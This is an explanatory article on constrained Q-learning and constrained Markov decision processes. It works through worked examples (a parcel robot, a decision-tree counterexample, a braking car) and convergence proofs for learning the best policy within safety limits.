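# Constrained Q-learning and constrained Markov decision processes: learning the best policy within safety limits

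## What is a constrained Markov decision process, and what does Q-learning learn?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well the action turned out. Over many attempts it works towards the behaviour that earns the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on that behaviour, such as a cap on speed or on the number of near-collisions per trip. The usual mathematical model of such a problem is the constrained Markov decision process. Q-learning is an old and simple algorithm for problems without these limits. In *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) adapted it to problems with limits and applied the result to automated lane changes on motorways.

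### States, actions and values

Suppose a robot carries parcels through an office building. It starts at a depot and drives to a junction. From there it can reach the customer's door through the lobby, which is quick, or through a service corridor, which is slow.

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes this task using states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The states are the robot's possible locations, which are the depot, the junction and the door. The actions are to go or wait at the depot, and to take the lobby or the corridor at the junction. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and action. Every move succeeds here, so they are all 0 or 1, but a lift that sometimes broke down would make some of them fractions. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on the route the robot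 took to get there. The rewards are −1 for driving from the depot to the junction, which uses battery, 10 for a delivery through the lobby, 6 for the later delivery through the corridor, and 0 for waiting.

The model also includes a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 percent of its value and a reward two steps away for 81 percent. The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its discounted rewards.

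A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities over actions, for each state. Every policy has a Q-function, which gives the expected discounted reward from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. Leaving the depot is worth −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4 if the robot's policy is always to use the corridor, and −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 if its policy is always to use the lobby.

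The highest achievable Q-function, written Q∗, satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, in which s′ stands for the next state and E for an average over the possible next states:

Q∗(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max over a′ of Q∗(s′, a′) ]

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. For the robot, Q∗ is 10 for the lobby and 6 for the corridor, and therefore 8 for leaving the depot. Waiting one step before leaving has a value of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the robot should leave immediately. An agent with Q∗ needs no further planning, because the best policy takes the action with the highest value in each state.

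### The Q-learning update

Solving the Bellman equation directly requires the transition probabilities, and an agent seldom knows them. Q-learning works from experience instead. The agent keeps a table with one number for each pair of state and action. After each step, in which it took action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in s′, it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

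The expression in square brackets is the target, a new estimate of the action's value. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards the target.

Suppose α = 0.5 and the robot's table already holds the right values at the junction, 10 and 6, but only 4 for leaving the depot. The robot leaves the depot, receives a reward of −1 and arrives at the junction. The target is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and the new entry is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 6. A second trip raises it to 7 and a third to 7.5. The error halves each time, so the entry approaches the true value, 8. In any finite table, the entries converge to Q∗ if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and lowers α at a suitable rate.

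The update used the value of the lobby, and it would have done so even if the robot had then turned into the corridor to explore. Q-learning is therefore an off-policy method, meaning that it uses data from one policy to learn the value of another, the one that always takes the highest-valued action. So an agent can learn from its own poor early attempts, or from recordings of someone else's driving. Constrained Q-learning changes the target by taking the maximum over safe actions only.

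### When a neural network replaces the table

A table is enough for a building with three places, but not for a car on a motorway, whose state includes the positions and speeds of the vehicles around it and almost never repeats exactly. The deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues described in 2015, replaces the table with a neural network that takes in a state and outputs a value for each action. Learning adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared difference between its output for (s, a) and the target.

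This creates two problems that the table did not have. First, consecutive transitions are similar, so a network trained on them in order drifts towards fitting the most recent ones. DQN therefore stores past transitions in a replay buffer and trains on random batches drawn from it. It can reuse old data this freely only because Q-learning is off-policy. Second, the network also computes its own training targets, so each update changes them. To reduce this effect, DQN computes the values inside the maximum with a second copy of the network, the target network, which changes more slowly. In the version that Kalweit and colleagues use, each update moves the target network's parameters a small part of the way towards the main network's.

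Both devices make training steadier, but they do not restore the convergence guarantee that holds for tables. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) introduces them as stabilisation ideas. One of the common pitfalls it lists is assuming that convergence with tables carries over to neural networks. For the same reason, a proof about constrained Q-learning with a table does not apply to the same method with a network.

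### Constraint functions and safe action sets

Suppose the building's manager does not want the robot to push through crowds. The manager could subtract a penalty from the robot's reward whenever it uses the lobby, a method called reward shaping. The manager would then have to decide how many units of delivery reward avoiding a crowded lobby is worth, and decide again whenever the delivery reward changed.

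The alternative is to state the limit separately. A constraint function c gives each state and action a number, and that number must not exceed a threshold β. Let c be the number of people whom the robot passes within a metre during a step. It is 4 for the lobby and 1 for the corridor, and the manager sets β = 2. The safe action set for this constraint contains the actions that pass the test:

S_c(s) = { a : c(s, a) ≤ β }

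With several constraint functions, such as one for people and one for noise, the safe action set S_C(s) contains only the actions that satisfy all of them. At the junction, the corridor is the only action in this set, so the robot is limited to a delivery worth 6. Doubling every reward would not change the set, and Kalweit and colleagues count this independence from reward scale among the advantages of their approach.

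### Four kinds of safety limit

The manager's rule is a single-step constraint, which the robot can check from the current state and action alone. If c_t is the cost at step t, a limit at every step requires c_t ≤ β for all t. Many real limits have a different form. Common ones restrict the cost over a window of steps, the expected total cost, or the total cost itself, which must stay within the limit with probability one.

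A window limit caps the cost of any w consecutive steps. Hosseini, Abbasi-Yadkori and Vakili (2026), in *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints*, study such limits in a simplified setting where the reward depends only on the action. One application is a recommendation system that must not show the same categories too often in any w consecutive recommendations. A window of one step gives a limit at every step, and a window as long as the run gives a limit on the whole run. They require every window to comply exactly, whereas Kalweit and colleagues use a looser multi-step constraint on the expected cost over the next H steps under the current policy, such as fewer than two lane changes in ten seconds.

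A limit on expected total cost requires E[c_0 + c_1 + …] ≤ B, averaged over all possible trips. A limit with probability one requires the total cost to be at most B on every trip, except for a set of trips with probability zero.

To show how these differ, the table compares four policies for the robot on six-minute trips. The cost of each minute is the number of people the robot passes within a metre. Under the last policy, the robot's route depends on whether it rains, which it does on half of all days.

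| Policy | Cost in each minute | At most 2 in any minute | At most 3 in any three consecutive minutes | Expected total at most 5 | Total at most 5 with probability one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trickle | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | meets | meets | breaks (6) | breaks |
| One crowd | 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0 | breaks | meets | meets (3) | meets |
| Two busy minutes | 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | meets | breaks (4) | meets (4) | meets |
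| Weather-dependent | dry: all 0; rain: all 1 | meets | meets | meets (3) | breaks (6 when it rains) |

Only one of the four limits implies another in general, because a total that never exceeds 5 cannot average more than 5. In the other cases, a policy can satisfy one limit and violate the next. The manager also cannot replace the budget with a tighter per-minute threshold. Keeping the total over six minutes to 5 with one fixed threshold would require a threshold of 5/6, and since the number of people passed is always a whole number, the robot could then never pass anyone.

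The main safety weakness of a limit on an average is that single runs can exceed it. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a driving policy can stay within its expected budget and still take isolated unsafe actions. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, give a simple example. An agent can go left or right. Left earns one unit of reward, does one unit of damage and lets the run continue, while right ends the run. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If only expected damage must not exceed 5, a policy that goes left with probability 5/6 at every step meets the limit exactly and earns the same average reward. But it goes left at least six times with probability (5/6)⁶, so about one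 run in three does more than 5 units of damage.

A limit on the expected number of unsafe visits also limits the risk in a single run, because the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most that expected number. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses this inequality to relate the two kinds of limit. For example, a policy with an expected 0.01 collisions per trip has at most a 1% chance of a collision on each trip. The bound is useful when the limit is far below one event per run. It gives no information for a limit of 5, since a probability can never exceed 1.

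Wachi and colleagues distinguish seven formulations in all, because a limit on a single step can also hold either on average or with certainty. Suppose a robot passes four people in its third minute on half of its trips and nobody in that minute on the others. Its expected cost for that minute is 2, and it would meet a per-step limit in expectation. The safe action set rules out the four-person minute altogether. According to the survey, stricter limits usually reduce reward. Algorithms for cumulative limits typically reach the required level of safety only once learning has converged, while those for limits at every step more often aim to keep the agent safe during training too.

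Another variant, from *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, requires that the running total of costs almost surely never exceed the budget. If costs can only add up, this is the same as requiring the final total to stay within the budget with probability one. The two differ when the total can also fall, as when a robot recharges its battery. A plan that recharges late could meet the limit on the final total even though the battery would run out halfway through the trip.

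### Two uses of one term

In most of the literature, "constrained Markov decision process" means an MDP with the table's third limit, on expected total cost, in the form Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* defines the problem as finding, for a given distribution over starting states, the policy with the highest expected discounted reward among those whose other expected discounted totals satisfy their thresholds. The starting distribution is part of the problem because the best policy can depend on it. That policy may also have to randomise, whereas an ordinary MDP has a single deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, notes that most work concentrates on expected-total limits, and *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision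 Processes* (2026) says the same of much of modern safe reinforcement learning.

Kalweit and colleagues use the term "constrained MDP" in both senses. Their introduction describes Altman's framework, which constrains expected auxiliary costs. Their formal definition instead adds to the MDP a set of constraint functions on single states and actions, and derives the safe action set S_C(s) from them. In that second sense, the optimal policy is the best one that always chooses from S_C(s). *Constrained Goal-directed Planar Graph Generation with Grammar-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also applies the term to limits on each action, and Castellano and colleagues apply it to their probability-one limit "in the literal sense", as an MDP subject to constraints. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) introduces constrained MDPs in the expected-total form, even though its method shares the name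 "constrained Q-learning" with that of Kalweit and colleagues.

A problem with limits on single actions is still an ordinary MDP with fewer actions available in some states, so the Bellman equation still applies. When the limit is on an expected total, whether an action is acceptable can depend on what the agent would have done on other runs. With a budget of 5, the weather-dependent robot may pass ten people on every rainy trip if it passes none on dry ones, so the state of the lobby on a rainy day doesn't determine whether ten is too many.

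Bellman's principle of optimality states that the rest of an optimal plan must be optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. The Q-learning update relies on this principle each time it takes the maximum at the next state. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) showed that when the limits apply to the expected frequencies of states and actions, the only optimal policy may violate the principle, and that limits on each realised path do not cause this problem.

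## How does constrained Q-learning use the safe action set?

Kalweit and colleagues restrict Q-learning to safe actions both in the maximum inside the update and in the agent's choice of action. They prove that a planning version of the method finds the best deterministic safe policy. They also give a small counterexample in which restricting only the agent's choice of action, and not the update, leads to a worse policy.

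### The restricted update

After the agent has taken action a in s and arrived in s′, the learner works through three steps.

1. It evaluates every constraint function on every action available in s′, which gives S_C(s′).
2. It looks up the table entries of those actions and takes the highest. This is the restricted maximum.
3. It moves the entry for (s, a) towards the reward plus the discounted restricted maximum.

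With Q_C for the constrained table, the update is:

Q_C(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q_C(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max over a′ in S_C(s′) of Q_C(s′, a′) ]

When the agent acts in a state s, it computes S_C(s) and takes the action in that set with the highest entry.

In the parcel robot example, only the corridor, worth 6, is in the safe action set at the junction, so the target for leaving the depot falls from 8 to −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4. With α = 0.5, the entry for leaving rises from 4 to 4.2 on the first trip and to 4.3 on the second, and it approaches 4.4 with further trips.

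The lobby's entry of 10 stays in the table. The update restricts only the choice at s′, so the learner can also use transitions in which the recorded action a was unsafe. The entry for such an action gives the value of breaking the limit once and obeying it from then on. It cannot affect any other entry, because no restricted maximum selects it. But an agent that took the highest entry at the junction would drive through the lobby, so the restriction must also apply when the agent acts. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (2020), which uses the same update to imitate an expert from recorded behaviour, repeats this requirement.

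The restricted maximum exists only if s′ has at least one safe action. On the motorway, Kalweit and colleagues treat staying in lane as always safe, but they also impose a keep-right rule, which can require a lane change when another car blocks it. The safety and keep-right rules together would then allow no action, so the safety rule takes priority.

### Constrained DQN, line by line

The neural-network version, Constrained DQN, makes the same change to a deep Q-network. In its basic form it learns from a fixed batch of recorded transitions:

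1. Initialise the Q-network, the target network Q′ and the replay buffer.
2. Draw a random batch of transitions (s_i, a_i, r_i, s′_i) from the buffer.
3. Compute the safe action set S_C(s′_i) for each transition.
4. Set each target to y_i = r_i + γ · max over a′ in S_C(s′_i) of Q′(s′_i, a′).
5. Adjust the Q-network to reduce the average of (y_i − Q(s_i, a_i))² over the batch.
6. Move the target network's parameters a small part of the way towards the Q-network's, and return to line 2.

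A separate loop controls the agent:

7. Observe the current state s_t.
8. Compute S_C(s_t).
9. Take the action in S_C(s_t) with the highest output of the Q-network, and return to line 7.

Deleting lines 3 and 8, and the references to the safe action set in lines 4 and 9, gives back ordinary DQN.

The program works out the safe action set from the next state in each stored transition, which contains no safety labels. An engineer who changes a speed limit can therefore retrain on the old recordings. For single-step constraints, the set for a stored state never changes during training, so the program can compute it once and keep it with the transition.

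Programs usually restrict the maximum to allowed actions by setting the values of forbidden actions to minus infinity. *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this in a DQN that balances the work on industrial assembly lines, both when the agent chooses an action and when the program computes the training loss. The forbidden actions in that paper are infeasible rather than unsafe, but the arithmetic is the same.

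Kalweit and colleagues collected their fixed batch of data in a simulator, using an exploratory policy that sampled actions at random. An agent that gathers its own data on a real road has to explore safely as well. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes a DQN with the same restricted target that explores by sampling uniformly from the safe action set. An action enters that set only after a check on a model of the system verifies that it is safe and that safe actions will remain available afterwards.

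### Safe Policy Extraction and its counterexample

A simpler approach, which Kalweit and colleagues call Safe Policy Extraction, uses the safe action set only when the agent acts. The agent learns an ordinary Q-function, then takes the highest-valued safe action. This is attractive because an engineer can add it to a finished agent without retraining. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *Elements of Effective Deep Reinforcement Learning towards Tactical Driving Decision Making*, trained a driving agent with deep Q-learning and then used simple rules at run time to remove obviously undesirable actions. They reasoned that even a well-trained agent can choose such an action because of noise in its observations or errors in the learned model, and that simple rules are easy to debug.

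The counterexample is a small decision tree with rewards only at the ends of its paths. At state s1, the agent chooses between an upper and a lower path. The lower path has no further choices and ends with a reward of 2. The upper path leads to s4, where one action leads through an unsafe state to a reward of 3 and the other leads safely to a reward of 1. All three ends are equally far from the start, so the table below omits discounting, which would shrink all three rewards by the same factor.

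In the whole tree, only the action at s4 that enters the unsafe state fails the safety test, so both actions at s1 pass.

| Method | Learned value of reaching s4 | Upper path at s1 | Lower path at s1 | What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 3 | 3 | 2 | Goes up and enters the unsafe state | 3 |
| Safe Policy Extraction | 3 | 3 | 2 | Goes up, then has to take the safe action at s4 | 1 |
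| Constrained Q-learning | 1 | 1 | 2 | Goes down | 2 |

Safe Policy Extraction obeys the limit but earns half the reward that a safe agent could. Ordinary Q-learning values s4 at 3 because the maximum in its learning target includes the unsafe action. This value passes back to s1 and makes the upper path look better than the lower one. The filter removes the unsafe action only once the agent has reached s4, when it can no longer take the lower path.

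More training would not help, because Q-learning has already converged to 3, the correct value for an agent that is allowed to enter the unsafe state. The filter then makes the agent follow a different policy, whose value at s4 is 1. With the restricted maximum, the learner computes the value of s4 for an agent that will obey the limit there, so the choice at s1 takes the lower value into account.

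The loss can be arbitrarily large. If the lower path gave a reward of 1,000 and the unsafe one 1,001, an agent using Safe Policy Extraction would still go up and finish with 1. In other problems there is no loss. With Safe Policy Extraction, the parcel robot values leaving the depot at 8 instead of 4.4, but this doesn't change its choice because the only alternative is to wait. Suppose the robot could also hand the parcel to a courier at the depot for an immediate reward of 5. It would turn the courier down, expecting 8, and then get only 4.4 by taking the corridor. A robot trained with the restricted update would use the courier.

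Whether a run-time filter is enough therefore depends on how much reward the Q-function attributes to forbidden actions. Liu and colleagues also penalised collisions, red-light violations and time spent in cycle lanes or oncoming lanes during training. When their rules forbid actions that the reward already penalises, the learned values of those actions are low and the filter seldom has to block them. Kalweit and colleagues used no such penalties when they tested Safe Policy Extraction on lane changing, and that agent never left its initial lane.

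### Filtering during training

An engineer might try to fix Safe Policy Extraction by also applying the filter during training. Whether this works depends on which action the program records when the filter overrides the agent.

Suppose the robot proposes the lobby, but the filter sends it through the corridor instead, for a reward of 6. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the value function on the action that the filter executed, since otherwise the function "assigns outcomes to actions that were never actually applied." The program then updates only the corridor's entry, and the lobby's entry keeps its initial value. If that value is 0, Q-learning's ordinary maximum at the junction is 6, which is right. If it is 20, as it might be in a program that sets high initial values to encourage exploration, the maximum stays at 20 and the robot overvalues leaving the depot.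 A neural network could output almost any number for an action that was never executed during training. The restricted maximum avoids the problem by leaving the lobby out.

The program can also record the proposed action, the lobby, with the corridor's outcome. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, take this approach by treating the filter as part of the environment. Every unsafe action then gets the value of the safe action that replaces it. The lobby and the corridor both have the value 6, and the ordinary maximum over all actions equals the maximum over safe actions. They prove that an agent trained this way can match the best safe policy, provided that the filter overrides only unsafe actions and stays in place after training. The second condition is important here because, without the filter, the two actions would tie at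 the junction and the robot might well choose the lobby.

Oh and colleagues also cite continuous-control studies in which a policy that did not account for its filter kept proposing unsafe actions. The filter kept overriding them, and the system oscillated. This is similar to the problem in the tree, where the policy also aims for an outcome that the filter blocks.

### Trees with more unsafe branches

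Kalweit and colleagues next measured how fast the restricted update learns. They extended the tree with B distracting branches, for B from 1 to 10. These branches have rewards of 3, 4 and so on up to B + 2, and each passes through an unsafe state. The two safe paths still give rewards of 1 and 2, so the best safe reward is always 2. With B = 1, the rewards are the same as in the original tree.

One experiment compared constrained Q-learning with reward shaping that used the strongest possible penalty, a reward of minus infinity for any move into an unsafe state. A single such move permanently sets its table entry to minus infinity. Both methods can therefore find the best safe path, so the comparison measures only how many samples each needs. Constrained Q-learning needed 25 percent fewer samples with one branch and up to 90 percent fewer with ten.

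The paper calls the baseline "vanilla" Q-learning where it reports these percentages, but refers to reward shaping in the description of the experiment, the caption of the results figure and the conclusion. The baseline was almost certainly reward shaping, because Q-learning without a penalty would converge to the unsafe path with the highest reward. It would never reach the best safe policy, so there would be no sample count to compare.

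Constrained Q-learning makes this saving because it receives the constraint function at the start, while the shaped learner finds out that a state is unsafe by entering it. If a learner tried all the paths equally often, a third of its attempts would go to an unsafe path with one branch, and ten in every twelve with ten branches. Avoiding those attempts would save about 33 and 83 percent, in the same range as the measured savings. The tree's design also favours the method, since every path with a higher reward than the best safe one is unsafe. The saving would be smaller in a task with few forbidden actions.

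An infinite penalty is also hard to use with neural networks. Kalweit and colleagues note that it greatly increases the variance of the reward, which can make training unstable. A finite penalty is easier to learn from but brings back the problem of choosing its size. They call their own mechanism action-space shaping, a term that Kalweit, Hügle and colleagues (2021) also used in the title of a conference paper on lane changes, *Q-learning with Long-term Action-space Shaping to Model Complex Behavior*.

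### Variants, and a method with the same initials

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* restricts the choice of action to the safe set in both the learning target and the agent's policy. It uses a learned safety function to determine which actions are allowed, so the safe set changes while it is being used to train the Q-function.

Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, replace the sharp line between safe and unsafe actions with probabilities. They start from a behaviour policy π_b, built from a trusted controller or from recordings without unsafe states. For a finite set of actions, their approach amounts to replacing the maximum at s′ with

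λ · ln( sum over a′ of π_b(a′ | s′) · exp( Q(s′, a′) / λ ) )

where λ is a positive number that sets how closely the agent must follow π_b. An action that the behaviour policy never takes has probability zero and drops out of the sum. As λ shrinks towards zero, the expression approaches the highest value among the actions that π_b does take. If those are exactly the safe actions, it becomes the restricted maximum. The safety of the method therefore rests on the behaviour policy. Lim and colleagues assume that it stays within safe states, and they accept that in practice it may leave them with a small probability.

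Kalweit and colleagues sometimes shorten constrained Q-learning to CQL, which also stands for conservative Q-learning, a different method. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) addresses the errors that arise when an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot test its estimates. The method keeps its value estimates low by penalising actions that the recordings do not support, so that the agent does not pursue rewards that exist only in its estimates. It uses no constraint functions. As Lim and colleagues point out, staying close to the data, as conservative and batch-constrained Q-learning both do, does not make an agent safe, because the data may include unsafe behaviour. If most of the parcel robot's recorded trips went through the crowded lobby, the recordings would support the lobby's high value, and conservative Q-learning would give the robot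 no reason to avoid it.

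## Why does restricting the maximum give the best safe policy?

A limit on single actions leaves an ordinary Markov decision process with fewer actions in some states, so the standard theory shows that the restricted update leads to the best safe policy. Kalweit and colleagues did not write out this argument. Their proof covers a planning method with limits over several steps, and they left further theory to future work. The argument for single-step constraints rests on four premises. One of them, that the agent always has a safe action, fails even in a very simple driving problem.

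### Deleting the unsafe actions

Suppose that a problem has finitely many states and actions and, for now, that S_C(s) contains at least one action in every state. Removing every action outside S_C(s), without changing the rewards or transition probabilities of the rest, gives a smaller problem. The policies of this smaller problem are exactly the policies of the original that always obey the limit. Each earns the same reward in both problems, so the best policy of the smaller problem is the best safe policy of the original.

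*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) describes the same reduction. Introductions to the subject often give every state the same actions, but *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) notes that this only simplifies the notation. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* allows different actions in different states and requires at least one in each.

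### The restricted update is a contraction

The restricted Bellman operator, T_C, turns any table Q into a new table:

(T_C Q)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · max over a′ in S_C(s′) of Q(s′, a′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of arriving in s′. The operator recomputes every entry at once from exact averages, whereas Q-learning moves one entry at a time towards a sampled target.

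Let ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖ stand for the largest difference between corresponding entries of two tables. The proof needs one fact about maxima. Suppose two functions f and g on the same set of actions never differ by more than D, and let a* be the action at which f is highest. Then

max f = f(a*) ≤ g(a*) + D ≤ max g + D

Swapping f and g gives the same inequality in the other direction, so the two maxima differ by at most D. For example, if f gives two routes the values 10 and 6 and g gives them 7 and 9, the functions differ by 3 on each route, but their maxima, 10 and 9, differ by only 1.

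Now apply T_C to two tables and compare the results. The rewards cancel, which leaves

|(T_C Q₁)(s, a) − (T_C Q₂)(s, a)| ≤ γ · sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · |max over S_C(s′) of Q₁ − max over S_C(s′) of Q₂| ≤ γ · ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

The last step holds because the fact about maxima applies in each next state and the probabilities add up to 1. Applying T_C once therefore shrinks the distance between any two tables to at most γ times what it was, which makes T_C a contraction.

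Banach's fixed-point theorem states that repeatedly applying a contraction to any starting table converges to a single table that the contraction leaves unchanged. This table is unique because the distance D between any two such tables must satisfy D ≤ γD, which is possible only if D = 0. Q_C∗ denotes this fixed point. With γ = 0.9, 22 applications reduce the error to less than a tenth of its initial value.

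In the parcel robot example, one value converges quickly and another slowly. If every entry starts at 100, the value of leaving the depot is 4.4 after two applications, which is the correct value when only the corridor is allowed. The value of waiting falls by only a tenth with each application, because the robot can always plan to wait again. It reaches its correct value, 0.9 × 4.4 = 3.96, at the 31st application.

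Value iteration plans by applying the Bellman operator repeatedly. *CertRL* (2020) gives a computer-checked proof that it converges, building on an earlier formal proof of Banach's theorem.

### Why the fixed point gives the best policy

Let V_C(s) be the highest value of Q_C∗(s, a) among the actions a in S_C(s). We still need to show that no safe policy earns more than V_C and that some safe policy earns exactly V_C. Light (2023) proves both in *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* for problems where the available actions vary by state.

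For the upper bound, choose a number M so large that no safe policy can earn more than M from any state. Whatever a safe policy does first, it earns at most the best possible sum of an immediate reward and γM, so this sum is also an upper bound. Repeating this step gives a sequence of upper bounds that converges to V_C. So no safe policy can earn more than V_C, even one that remembers its entire history. Randomising does not help either, since an average of several values never exceeds the highest of them.

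Taking the highest-valued safe action in each state earns V_C. Under this policy, V_C in every state equals the immediate reward plus the discounted V_C of the next state. By the same contraction argument without the maximum, the only solution to this equation for a fixed policy is that policy's own value, so this policy's value is V_C. This deterministic policy is therefore optimal from every starting state, which Grand-Clément calls uniformly optimal.

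### What Q-learning needs in order to converge

Q-learning uses samples instead of exact averages, so it must try each relevant action repeatedly and lower its learning rate. The usual condition is that the learning rates add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. Rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on for successive updates of an entry meet this condition. The infinite sum lets the learner correct any initial value, however wrong, and the finite sum of squares lets random errors average out. A constant rate of 0.5 worked for the parcel robot only because every trip gave the same outcome. With random outcomes, the entries would keep fluctuating.

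*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) uses the proof language Lean to verify that ordinary Q-learning converges. The theorem covers an agent that follows a fixed exploratory policy and learns from one long run. Under that policy, the agent must be able to get from any state-action pair to any other, and the possible numbers of steps it takes to return to a pair must not all be multiples of a fixed number greater than one. The learning rate at step t is 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1, a range that Zhang attributes to the proof technique. The theorem requires every state to have the same actions, but it still applies to the restricted problem if each forbidden action becomes a second name for a safe action in the same state, because the ordinary maximum then equals the restricted one.

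The agent only has to try the safe actions, because the restricted maximum never uses the Q-value of an unsafe one. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) proves that a version of Q-learning converges when it samples only the state-action pairs it has not yet found to be unsafe.

### Three premises about the limit

The proof requires the constraint to depend only on the current state and action. Suppose the building's manager allows the robot to pass at most three people in any three consecutive minutes. The robot may then pass two people if it passed no one in the last two minutes, but not if it passed two in the last minute, and its location does not show which case applies. The engineer can fix this by adding the counts for the last two minutes to the state. There are ten ways for two such counts to add up to at most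 three, so the table may need ten times as many rows. Recording the past is not enough by itself to enforce a limit on an expected total, because that total also depends on other runs.

The agent must also know the constraint exactly. The proof holds for any non-empty sets of allowed actions, including wrong ones, so convergence is not evidence that the policy is safe. If the robot's sensor counts two people in the lobby instead of four, the lobby enters the safe action set, the table converges just as reliably, and the robot drives through the crowd. Taking the maximum makes such errors worse because the agent regularly chooses a wrongly allowed action if its reward is high. Wrongly excluding a safe action can reduce the reward or leave the agent with no allowed action. For example, if the sensor counts three people in the corridor as well as four in the lobby, the safe action set at the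 junction is empty.

Finally, the safe action sets must not change with the policy. The fact about maxima compares two functions over the same set, and it fails when the sets differ. For example, if a table has values of 10 for the lobby and 6 for the corridor, its maximum is 10 over both routes but 6 over the corridor alone. The maxima differ by 4 even though the table is the same. Limits that depend on the agent's future behaviour cause this problem, because two tables can lead to different policies and therefore different safe sets. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) face a related difficulty in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*. Their update is a contraction while the safety values stay fixed, but they can no longer guarantee this once those values follow the policy being learned.

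### The braking car

The remaining premise is that every state the agent can reach has a safe action. A car approaching a wall shows how this premise can fail. The state is the car's distance d to the wall and its speed v, both whole numbers. At each step the driver changes the speed by −1, 0 or 1, without going below zero, and the car then moves forward by its new speed. The rule is that the car must not pass the wall in the current step, so the new speed must be at most d.

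At distance 2 and speed 3, braking obeys the rule. The speed drops to 2 and the car moves two units, which brings it exactly to the wall. At the next step, the car's new speed can only be 1, 2 or 3, all of which take it past the wall. The safe action set is then empty, so the restricted maximum does not exist.

The driver's mistake came earlier. The car could have reached distance 2 and speed 3 by accelerating from distance 5 and speed 2, which the rule also permits. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a similar example of a fast vehicle close to an obstacle, which is safe now but becomes dangerous under every policy.

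How a program handles a state with no safe actions affects what the agent learns. Suppose the reward at each step is the distance covered, γ is 0.9, and the program ends the run at such a state and gives it a value of zero. From distance 5 and speed 2, accelerating covers three units and then two before the car reaches a state with no safe actions, for a value of 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8. The best way to stop in time covers two, two and one, for a value of 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 4.61. The agent therefore learns to accelerate towards a certain crash, even though every action it has considered obeys the rule.

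If the program instead sets the maximum over an empty set to minus infinity, updates to the table carry this value back through braking at distance 2 to accelerating at distance 5, and the agent learns not to accelerate. But it can learn this only from experience of states with no safe action, either in training or in recorded data. The contraction proof also no longer applies directly, because it assumes finite entries. Castellano and colleagues restore the argument by applying it only to the state-action pairs whose values stay finite.

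In the motorway experiments by Kalweit and colleagues, a separate controller in the traffic simulator handled acceleration and the distance to the car ahead. The learning agent chose only between lanes, so it did not have to learn when to brake.

### Viable states

A state is viable if some policy can satisfy the single-step constraints for ever from there. For the car, full braking from speed v covers v − 1 units in the first step, v − 2 in the next, and so on down to 0. The total is v(v − 1)/2. If the distance to the wall is at least this much, full braking obeys the rule at every step. If it is less, no policy can stop in time, because no policy can slow the car down any faster. The viable states are therefore exactly those with

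d ≥ v(v − 1)/2

At speed 3 the car needs a distance of 3, so distance 2 is too short.

A new speed w is acceptable only if the next state is viable too. The car will then be at distance d − w, which must be at least w(w − 1)/2, so w must satisfy w(w + 1)/2 ≤ d. At distance 5, the car may travel at speed 2, which needs a distance of 3, but not at speed 3, which needs 6. This condition again depends only on the current state and action, so an engineer can use it as an ordinary constraint function in place of the original rule.

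With the new rule, every viable state has an acceptable action, and every acceptable action leads to another viable state. The contraction proof therefore applies to the viable states alone. The new rule excludes no policy that obeys the original rule for ever, since such a policy can never enter a state from which obeying it is impossible. The result is the best policy among all those that stay safe for ever. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that control theorists call it persistent or recursive feasibility when the constraints remain satisfiable.

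### Finding viable states by backward pruning

Few problems have a formula as simple as the car's. A general procedure removes states in rounds:

1. Start with every state that does not itself break the rule. For the car, these are the states with d ≥ 0.
2. Remove each state in which no action is certain to lead to a state still in the set.
3. Repeat the removal until a round changes nothing.

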